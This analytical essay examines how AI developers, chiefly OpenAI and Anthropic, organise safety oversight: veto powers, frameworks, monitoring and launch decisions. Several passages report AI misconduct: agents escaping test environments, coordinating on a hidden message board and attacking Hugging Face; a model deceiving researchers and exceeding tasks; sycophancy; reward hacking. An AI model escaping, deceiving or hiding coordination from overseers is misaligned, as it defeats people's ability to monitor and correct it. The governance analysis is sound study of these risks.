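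The idea is older than AI. In 1972 a British committee chaired by Lord Robens concluded in *Safety and Health at Work* that the main responsibility for preventing accidents lies with those who create the risks and those who work with them. The committee thought that too much detailed law had led people to see safety as a set of rules imposed by outsiders. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme on a similar principle of personal responsibility, and aviation rules give final responsibility to an accountable executive who controls the money and staff. But Robens's own career shows that an organisation can neglect a risk it controls. He chaired the National Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto the village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. The Board fully controlled its tips but had no policy for keeping them stable.

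### What a separate officer can't easily do

A separate officer tends to learn of problems late, when there is a finished model to test. Suppose a training run takes 60 days, and on day 10 somebody introduces a faulty grader, the program that scores the model's answers. If a researcher on the project notices on day 12, the team loses two days of work, but if an officer finds the fault on day 60, the team loses 50. The officer's objection is just as correct as the researcher's, but the chief executive has a much better reason to overrule it, because accepting it means discarding 50 days of work.

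The officer may also lack the technical detail needed to spot problems in training. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines call for AI agents that find and repair flawed training environments, in which a model can earn high scores by cheating. They also call for tracking whether a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. An officer who saw only the final scores could mistake either problem for good performance. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. The people who set up those uses know best where to look for that influence.

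Safety staff who work close to the models make a similar point. OpenAI dismissed three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026, for reasons they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Korbak had helped to investigate why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, which would be hard to do from test reports alone. They also wrote that they depend on outside experts to work out what to do about the risks.

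Even an officer who finds a problem early may lack the resources to fix it. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team, a separate group set up to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, had never received the computing power the company had promised it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. An officer has to ask for that computing power. A research head can take it out of the research budget, but can also decide that 20% is too much.

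Finally, if safety belongs to another department, engineers may stop thinking of it as part of their work, or come to see the safety staff as opponents. In 2024, after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned, OpenAI moved the team's researchers into the main research organisation. Critics took this as a sign that the company wasn't serious about safety, but several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an us-versus-them attitude.

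A supporter of independent officers can answer most of these arguments without giving up the officer, who is supposed to have expert staff and computing power anyway. The company could also let those staff watch training from the first day. This would be expensive, and it would use scarce researchers who could have been making the models safer directly. The worry that a separate safety team makes engineers careless is harder to answer, because a stronger officer might make the problem worse. It also has the least evidence behind it, at least for AI developers. The evidence is a few experts' impressions of one team, which don't show that the team's separation made anyone else careless.

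### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's leaders made this case in July 2026, when they put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment. In a memo to staff seen by Maxwell Zeff of WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED in a statement that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

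Chen gives two different reasons. The one in the memo is about coordination. If models come out faster, handing them back and forth between departments takes up more of the available time. The one in the statement is about influence, and it responds to the complaint that safety staff arrive too late to change anything. Both are reasonable, but faster releases could equally be a reason for a stronger independent check, since people in a hurry make more mistakes. Neither reason covers what should happen when the safety staff are well informed, involved from the start, and still think the release should be delayed.

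Axios reported that OpenAI announced a pause in August, weeks after the merger, and that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. The pause is some evidence that a company can stop even when research and safety share a boss, though the timing doesn't show that the merger helped.

Anthropic has made a related argument about the whole company. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models, and gives this as a main reason for a safety-minded company to build them. This supports putting safety researchers beside the people who train the models, but it does not imply that the same person should both train a model and approve it. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Google DeepMind described a more divided arrangement, in which a council led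 by Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, analyses the risks and recommends safety measures, and works with a separate internal review group whose chairs include the chief operating officer.

### Doing the work and judging it

Much of the dispute treats two questions as one. The first is who does the safety work, and the second is who decides whether it is good enough. Safety work includes repairing a faulty grader, training a model to refuse dangerous requests and building a monitoring system. Judging that work means reviewing the result and deciding whether the company may go ahead. A company can answer the two questions separately, which gives four possible arrangements.

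| | Builders judge the result | Somebody else judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Builders do the safety work** | A research head makes the model safer and approves it | A research head makes the model safer, and an officer, committee or outsider approves it |
| **A separate team does the safety work** | The team studies the model and advises the research head | The team proposes the safeguards, and somebody outside research approves them |

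The arguments about late discovery, technical detail and computing power mostly support the top row. The arguments for an independent officer, about launch dates and softened reports, mostly support the right-hand column. Someone could accept both and want builders to do the safety work while somebody else judges it. OpenAI's merger changed who manages the safety work, but critics were mainly worried about who would judge it.

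The two already overlapped before the merger. According to Stan, Johannes Heidecke's work as head of safety systems covered model alignment and reward systems, which shape a model's behaviour, as well as the evaluations that check the model for dangerous capabilities. A separate safety department can therefore end up evaluating its own work too. If its head designed a safeguard, they have a reason to find it adequate, no matter whom they report to.

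People who judge whether a model is safe also need to know a good deal about the work of building it. OpenAI expects rigorous safety cases to be harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft inspector can compare a wing with many earlier wings, but someone judging a new kind of model has fewer precedents and depends more on the builders' explanations. This is probably the best reason to let builders take part in the judging, but it is a weaker reason to let them do it alone, because a judge who depends on their explanations will find it hard to check them.

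### When one person weighs speed against safety

If research and safety have separate heads who disagree about a launch, they may put their arguments in writing, colleagues may hear of the dispute, and the chief executive may have to settle it. An executive who runs both may weigh the same concerns without telling anyone. The decision may well be a good one, but directors can't easily ask about concerns the executive never voiced.

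At OpenAI, the next level of management is also part of research. According to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese reports to Mark Chen, so a dispute between speed and safety could be settled entirely inside the research organisation.

Supporters can reply that responsibility changes how people behave. In the invented launch, the manager who wrote "below threshold" was responsible for shipping the model but apparently not for what happened afterwards. A manager who would have to repair the model and explain the failure might have wanted the ten-day test. OpenAI's guidelines rely on this effect. Under them, 凤凰网 reports, the senior managers in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance appraisals.

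Personal responsibility should work well for problems that show up often and soon, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a shortcut adds a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. A manager who takes it for three years will have three clean appraisals about 97% of the time (0.99³), along with credit for the time saved. By the time of an accident, the manager may have been promoted or left. For the dangers that AI developers most fear, personal responsibility therefore gives the people who build the models a weaker incentive than it gives a construction foreman, who sees minor injuries every year.

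Critics' second objection, raised by Constantin, is that no single team at OpenAI now sees all the risks a model poses. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the assessment of catastrophic risks among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but not that different people now lead the work on different dangers. A model could seem tolerable to both the biology lead and the cybersecurity lead, yet be able to break into a laboratory's computers and use what it found there. The research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, who is in a position to combine their findings, but it is unclear whether Jain has the time and staff to do so.

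The strength of these objections depends on why safety measures fail. Making the same people responsible for safety and for building the models should help if developers mostly miss dangers because the right people find out too late, but it could make things worse if developers mostly know of the dangers and go ahead because waiting is expensive.

### Possible remedies

A company can leave safety work with the builders and still have someone else check their judgments, most simply by requiring a second signature. OpenAI's guidelines go further and require senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case for a training run. Each of them can reportedly veto the run. The company was putting the guidelines into effect in September 2026 and expected to revise them.

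Three vetoes stop many more unsafe runs if the people who hold them think independently. Suppose each reviewer would block an unsafe run half of the time. If their judgements are independent, at least one of them blocks it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same summary and share the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 50%. Independent reviewers would also hold up about 27% of safe runs if each wrongly blocks one in ten. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, warned in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) that a second inspector can make inspection less reliable, because each inspector counts on the other. He wanted companies to build quality into the product instead of depending on inspection, which is close to the argument for leaving safety with the people who build the models.

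A separate reviewer can help with the shared summary. Under the same guidelines, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissenting report that the training team has to answer. Because disagreeing is now somebody's job, an objection no longer depends on one person's courage. But the reviewer still works for the company, and may know that the training team will review the reviewer's own project next month.

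In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments, in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Such assessors can tell a company that its safety work is inadequate, but someone with authority still has to act on their findings.

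The simplest remedy is to require a record of the trade-off. Before the decision, an executive who runs both research and safety would write down what the safer option is, how much time or money it would take, why the company is rejecting it and what evidence would change the decision. In the hypothetical launch, most people would be reluctant to sign an entry such as "Skipped a ten-day repeat test, although better prompts gave 31% on a small sample." Such records would also provide some of the scarce dated evidence that outsiders need to judge whether objections change decisions.

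OpenAI's guidelines provide for part of this. Under them, the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety cases, auditors should have enough access to verify them, and the company should keep tamper-proof logs of what its models do in training, testing and internal use. But these logs don't show which precautions managers considered and dropped. An executive recording those decisions can also write a bland entry, so someone outside research has to read the entries and ask questions.

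The veto for the head of safety has a similar weakness. It matters most when a research vice president wants to go ahead with a run and the head of safety does not. At OpenAI, Jain might have to use it against Glaese, who is also Jain's boss.

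## Have safety leaders changed decisions at OpenAI?

OpenAI's head of safety reportedly gained a veto in September 2026. Under the company's older rules, safety staff look for dangers and recommend precautions, but the chief executive decides. Safety staff are publicly known to have lost several arguments since 2023. OpenAI has also delayed, paused or cancelled work for safety reasons at least three times, but it has not named the people who pressed for those decisions.

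### Who decides under the rules

The main procedure is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers models that might contribute to severe harm, meaning a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Before a release it works roughly like this:

1. Testers report on what the model can do to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
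2. The group judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds, High or Critical.
3. If it has, the group reads a second report, on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.
4. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

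Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can decide without the group, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The Safety Advisory Group couldn't stop a release by withholding approval, as the safety officer did in the invented launch.

The group does have some leverage. It decides whether the framework covers unclear cases, and it can call for deeper tests. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they could find out if the chief executive overrules it.

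The head of safety has even less formal power than the group. Under the framework, the "safety organization leader" shares oversight of the rules but has no separate vote on a launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European requirements, adds little to that power. The head of safety systems and the head of preparedness are among those who may propose changes to the document, but the legal department runs the process.

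The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its leaders included chief executive Sam Altman, according to CIO Dive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the board can reverse management's decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

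The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, did so in a memorandum of understanding. Under these conditions, the committee stays with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the corporation. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter is a director of the foundation and may observe the corporation's board meetings, but is not a member of that board.

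This is the strongest stop authority in OpenAI's rules, but it belongs to part-time directors who rely largely on management to tell them when they might need to use it. Their explicit power is to halt releases, but the worst known accident at OpenAI happened during testing.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used the power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a delay until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

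Any such check also depends on management reporting honestly. Before the Safety Advisory Group existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that this body had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

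### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over four years. The promise didn't include computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would equal only 2% of the new total. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* overstates the promise by describing it as 20% of the company's compute.

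The team didn't get even that, because OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, according to the people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. Leike resigned the same month and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time. Altman publicly agreed with him that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

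This is the clearest recorded case of a safety leader losing a dispute at OpenAI. Leike objected under his own name, the chief executive conceded at least part of his point, and several other people gave Fortune a similar account. But the public dispute was about research priorities, not whether to hold back a particular model, and a head of safety who fails to get enough chips could still persuade the company to change a launch.

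The resignation, unlike the requests, may have led OpenAI to create the Safety and Security Committee, which it announced within two weeks. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* connected the two events. The timing suggests a link, but OpenAI had also just begun to train its next major model and had its own reasons to want a review.

### Three launches in 2024 and 2025

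OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, that version made the Preparedness team responsible for researching, evaluating and forecasting risks, and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. GPT-4o was an early test of whether OpenAI would delay a launch until the team's reports were ready.

Safety staff apparently did not change OpenAI's launch plans for GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that they had felt pressure to finish testing in about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that they had been able to complete the tests in a week, but agreed that the schedule was too tight. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut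 corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had worked 20-hour days, and that an analysis after the launch put the model above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. In its published report on GPT-4o, OpenAI rated persuasion as borderline medium, a level at which its rules allowed release.

The accounts are good evidence that the launch date determined how long the tests could take. We can learn little from them about safety leaders' influence, because no named person is on record asking for a delay, and someone who resented the schedule may still have signed off on the result.

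Complaints about the pace continued. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. He may have believed this, since automated tests had made the work faster, but a head of safety who told a newspaper otherwise would also risk losing the job.

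Two weeks later, on April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to the account OpenAI published on May 2, 2025, the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the release the wrong decision.

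In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had also raised doubts, but that OpenAI had given more weight to figures on how often users returned. Neither the newspaper's account nor the company's shows a safety executive objecting. The Safety Advisory Group probably would not have reviewed the case, because ten days before the release a new version of the framework had dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

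The testers' objection didn't stop the update, but it led OpenAI to announce that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could block future launches even if the only evidence was somebody's judgement. OpenAI also admitted in writing that the testers were right, which happens rarely, and did so only after a very visible failure.

OpenAI was more cautious with the third launch. In July 2025 Altman announced that an open-weight model, which anyone could download and modify, would not come out the following week as planned. The team needed more time to review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, said OpenAI could not withdraw such a model once people had it. The company released it in early August, about three weeks late. According to OpenAI's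 published report, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests of a version that OpenAI had deliberately trained to be more dangerous, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold.

The group did some work on the model, and OpenAI delayed its launch, but it is unclear whether the group asked for the delay. Altman and Clark publicly explained the delay, and both were on the side of the company that builds and releases models.

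### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees wrote to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quoted the employees' statement that the company added no security measures afterwards, and called for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

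The Times reporters saw the emails containing the warning, and OpenAI's own investigation supports part of the story. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. Those signs appeared weeks before the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

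Better monitoring would therefore probably have helped, although the measures the two employees had in mind might not have caught the message board. Hindsight may also make the executives look worse than they deserve. If staff at a large company send fifty such warnings a year, reporters are most likely to hear about the two that came before a disaster.

Staff told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. This comes from a Chinese summary of the investigation by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, which doesn't identify the executives who answered the emails, so it is unclear who turned the warning down. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels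 for raising concerns.

It is unclear whether the emails reached the head of safety systems or the Safety Advisory Group. If they did not, the division of labour may be part of the reason. OpenAI treated the isolation of its test environments largely as a security matter, and security had its own chief. The advisory group's main task was to review models before deployment. A safety executive can have a lot of influence over releases but none over the tests that come before them, and by 2026 those tests had themselves become dangerous.

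### The pause on Astra

After the incident, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, alongside the released GPT-5.6 Sol.

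OpenAI then tested Astra, a new model that was not involved in the attack. After a few days of tests, on the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful hacking.

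OpenAI wrote of the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that these decisions caused, and a company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen something less disruptive. The framework seems to have mattered a lot. It had established years earlier that a model with these abilities would need safeguards even during development, so in August nobody had to argue that point from scratch. By May 2026 OpenAI also said it treated a model as over a threshold if it could not rule this out, and it treated Astra this way.

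If the framework was the main cause, safety staff changed the decision mostly by writing the rule in 2023. David Robinson, who later resigned over OpenAI's culture, helped draft it. The head of safety in August 2026 may have needed only to report the test results.

But the rule left room for choice. For a model at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the framework's guideline was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI instead slowed development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and continued some training and testing under the new controls. This is defensible because the company had not yet confirmed that Astra was over the threshold and was specifying the safeguards at the same time. A stricter reading would have required stopping all development first. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements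 names the person who chose the milder reading.

The public comments don't settle it either. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, Axios reported. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, said he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). Both could have written this whether the safety team had forced the pause, Altman had ordered it, or everyone had quickly agreed. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models had just attacked another company, so even a chief executive with no interest in safety might have paused.

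One change that followed gives staff clearer authority to stop work. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This would take about an hour, compared with the two and a half hours that reportedly passed in the earlier incident before somebody ended the training run by hand. The teams are also expected to pause when in doubt, whereas the Preparedness Framework allows a launch to go ahead without the advisory group's recommendation.

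### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model released at the start of the month. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that during internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

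This cancellation is the best evidence so far that safety tests can change a release at OpenAI, because the company gave up a whole product rather than delaying it by a few weeks. It came after the safety teams had moved into the research organisation, where critics had predicted they would have less leverage to block a product.

The case is better evidence about the effect of tests than about the influence of safety leaders. A model that deceives its users and ignores their instructions is unsafe, but it is also a bad product, so a sales director might have cancelled it too. Suppose a company with a powerful head of safety would cancel such a model 90% of the time, and a company whose chief executive merely dislikes unreliable products would do so 80% of the time. If the two kinds of company seemed equally likely beforehand, the cancellation would raise the probability of the first to only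 about 53%. A decision about a model that customers would love but safety staff considered dangerous would be stronger evidence of whether safety leaders have influence.

Disagreement inside the company continued after the cancellation. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of an Axios report.

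### Who held the posts

Few people have held a senior safety post at OpenAI for long.

| Post or team | Leaders since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry, from October 2023 until OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, until early 2025; Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng, until 2024; Johannes Heidecke, until July 2026; Saachi Jain since then |
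| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, July 2023 to May 2024 (dissolved) |
| Alignment science | John Schulman, until August 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage, until October 2024 (dissolved) |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam, until February 2026 (dissolved) |

When OpenAI announced the board committee in May 2024, it named Madry, Weng and Schulman among the members. By the end of November, none of them still held the same post. In December 2025 the company was again looking for a head of preparedness, and Altman advertised the job.

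Not all of these changes were defeats. Madry moved to research on AI reasoning, and Weng first received a promotion. Turnover has also been high elsewhere at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, the product chief, the head of the video service Sora and the chief technology officer for business customers all left on one day in April. Still, rapid turnover probably weakens a job that depends on persuasion. Someone eight months into the job has seen few launches and had little time to earn the trust of the people who run them. A new head may also not know what the previous one objected to, or what the company promised in reply.

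Heidecke lasted about two years, longer than most of OpenAI's safety leaders. In the reorganisation that followed in July 2026, OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years, after an earlier attempt that did not last. Weng had held Mia Glaese's title, vice president of research and safety, in her last months at the company, according to a November 2024 TechCrunch report, although The Next Web called Glaese's role newly created.

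A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. A spokesperson answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the newspaper did not withdraw its story. Nobody appears to have lost a job (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

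The two sides differ mainly on whether the people who now lead the work on each danger still form a team. Knowing who now writes the combined risk reports that the 2023 framework assigned to the Preparedness team would help settle this. If Jain or someone working for Jain writes them, the change may be mostly in name. If the advisory group instead gets a separate report from each research leader, OpenAI has lost the combined assessment that the team was meant to provide. The timing was awkward either way, because barely a week after the reported break-up, the framework that the team had been created to run led OpenAI to pause work on Astra.

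### What the cases add up to

| Episode | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Outcome | Evidence about safety leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI's leaders | Leaders refused requests; Leike resigned | Strong evidence of a defeat, but over resources |
| GPT-4o tests, May 2024 | Unnamed safety staff | Not named | Launch on schedule | Fair on the rushed tests; no known request for a delay |
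| Sycophantic update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Not named | Release, withdrawal, then a new rule | Strong on the objection; no safety executive known to be involved |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Not named | Not named; Altman announced it | Delay of about three weeks | Weak; the advisory group reviewed the tests |
| Security warnings before the Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Two employees | Unnamed executives | No new measures, according to the employees | Strong on the objection; the head of safety's part is unknown |
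| Pause on Astra, August 2026 | Internal testers and experts who assessed the model | Not named | Paused work; release in September | Good evidence that the framework mattered; weak on any person |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal testers | Not named | Cancelled release | Good evidence that tests mattered; weak on any person |

The defeats are better documented than the successes, partly because people who lose an argument have more reason to talk to a reporter. In the four episodes where the concern did not prevail at first, staff were asking for chips, time or monitoring, or had only an impression that something was wrong. In the two strongest successes they had a test result, and in Astra's case also a rule that said what should happen next. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the idea that safety staff at OpenAI are more likely to prevail with a test result than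 with a warning.

To find out whether the post or Altman's own judgement was decisive, an investigator would need to know what Altman intended to do before hearing from the safety staff. A launch schedule from the week before the Astra tests would help, as would any message in which Altman or another executive argued for going ahead. The investigator would also need the advisory group's dated recommendation and the decision that followed. Under the framework, OpenAI keeps records of the reports to the group and its reasoning, so some of this material should already exist. The board committee's minutes would show whether directors had asked for a change or heard about a disagreement.

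Even a complete file on Astra would cover only one decision, made under exceptional pressure. A count over several years would be more useful. Suppose the advisory group made 40 recommendations, and the chief executive had already planned to do what 30 of them recommended. Only the other ten can show whether the group has influence. If the chief executive changed the plan in eight of those, the group has real authority despite lacking a veto. If the plan changed in only one, the chief executive's judgement protects the public, and the group mostly supplies information. OpenAI could publish each year how often the group disagreed with management's plan and how often the plan then changed, without revealing anything about a particular model.

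## Have safety executives changed decisions at Anthropic and other developers?

Unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) formally shares the final decision with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jared Kaplan, who became RSO in 2024, has publicly defended both a decision to apply stricter safeguards and a decision to drop a promise to pause. But there is no publicly known case of the RSO and Amodei disagreeing, so it is hard to tell whether the post affected either decision. A dispute at Meta is better documented because a lawsuit made the company's safety executives' messages public.

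### What the RSO can do

Besides signing Risk Reports, the RSO is responsible under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy for ensuring that the policy's work has enough resources. The RSO also interprets unclear wording in the policy and checks that major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy Claude, are consistent with it. The contract review could matter as much as the vote on models, because if a sales team promises a customer a new model by March, everyone else has a reason to finish the tests by February.

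The RSO shares most of the important decisions with other people, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the RSO, who inform the board and the Trust afterwards |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the Trust must approve as well |
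| Changing the policy | The chief executive and the RSO propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust |
| Ordering an outside review of a Risk Report | The Trust can request one, and Anthropic must then carry it out |
| Choosing the outside reviewer | Anthropic selects, after consulting the board; the Trust must approve |

The Trust gained its powers over outside review only in April 2026, as Anthropic records in its list of changes.

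The RSO can also require an outside review without anyone's agreement, but only for a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If the RSO judges that the public version of such a model's Risk Report omits information an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give a reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. The board, the Trust and the chief executive can each trigger the same review. But the reviewer receives the report at about the same time as the directors, after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, so a critical review would embarrass the company without necessarily stopping anything.

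Anthropic must send complaints about the RSO to at least one director, promptly investigate every suspected breach of the policy, document its findings and update the board every quarter. It must tell the board immediately if a complaint proves justified and involves a material safety risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not say who should investigate. When the RSO is also a co-founder, almost any employee investigating them would be far more junior.

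### One approval, from draft to decision

Suppose Anthropic wants a new model to run thousands of experiments on its own. Models that do fully autonomous research on a large scale always fall under the rules for Risk Reports. Anthropic's specialists draft a report concluding that the model is unlikely to sabotage the work. Colleagues then look for weaknesses, and one points out that the monitoring system checks only 60% of the model's actions. The draft goes to Amodei and the RSO with that comment attached. The RSO wants to wait a month so that engineers can extend the monitoring. Amodei thinks 60% is enough to start with.

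The policy has no procedure for a tie, so presumably the RSO and the chief executive must both agree, which would let either veto anything that has not started. But Risk Reports come out only every three to six months and also cover models already in use. If the experiments began two months ago and the gap in the monitoring was found later, a deadlock over the report would leave the model running. A deadlock therefore favours the RSO before a model goes into use and the chief executive afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review before internal use, which is when an RSO's objection would have the most effect.

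The directors might not hear about the deadlock. Amodei and the RSO must promptly inform the board and the Trust once they have approved a report, but they have no such duty if they can't agree on one. The RSO could still approach a director or raise it in one of the Trust's regular briefings. Amodei could perhaps look for another RSO, since the policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer.

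Who must approve the decision may depend on how Amodei argues for it. If he answers that rivals already run similar models with less monitoring, so waiting would make nobody safer, he is relying on marginal risk. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve it. The RSO makes the judgement calls about how the policy applies, and could insist that their approval is required. But if the RSO and the chief executive agree with each other, they can play down the comparison with rivals and keep the decision to themselves.

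The founders and employees of Anthropic can together overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is unclear whether they could do so over a single Risk Report.

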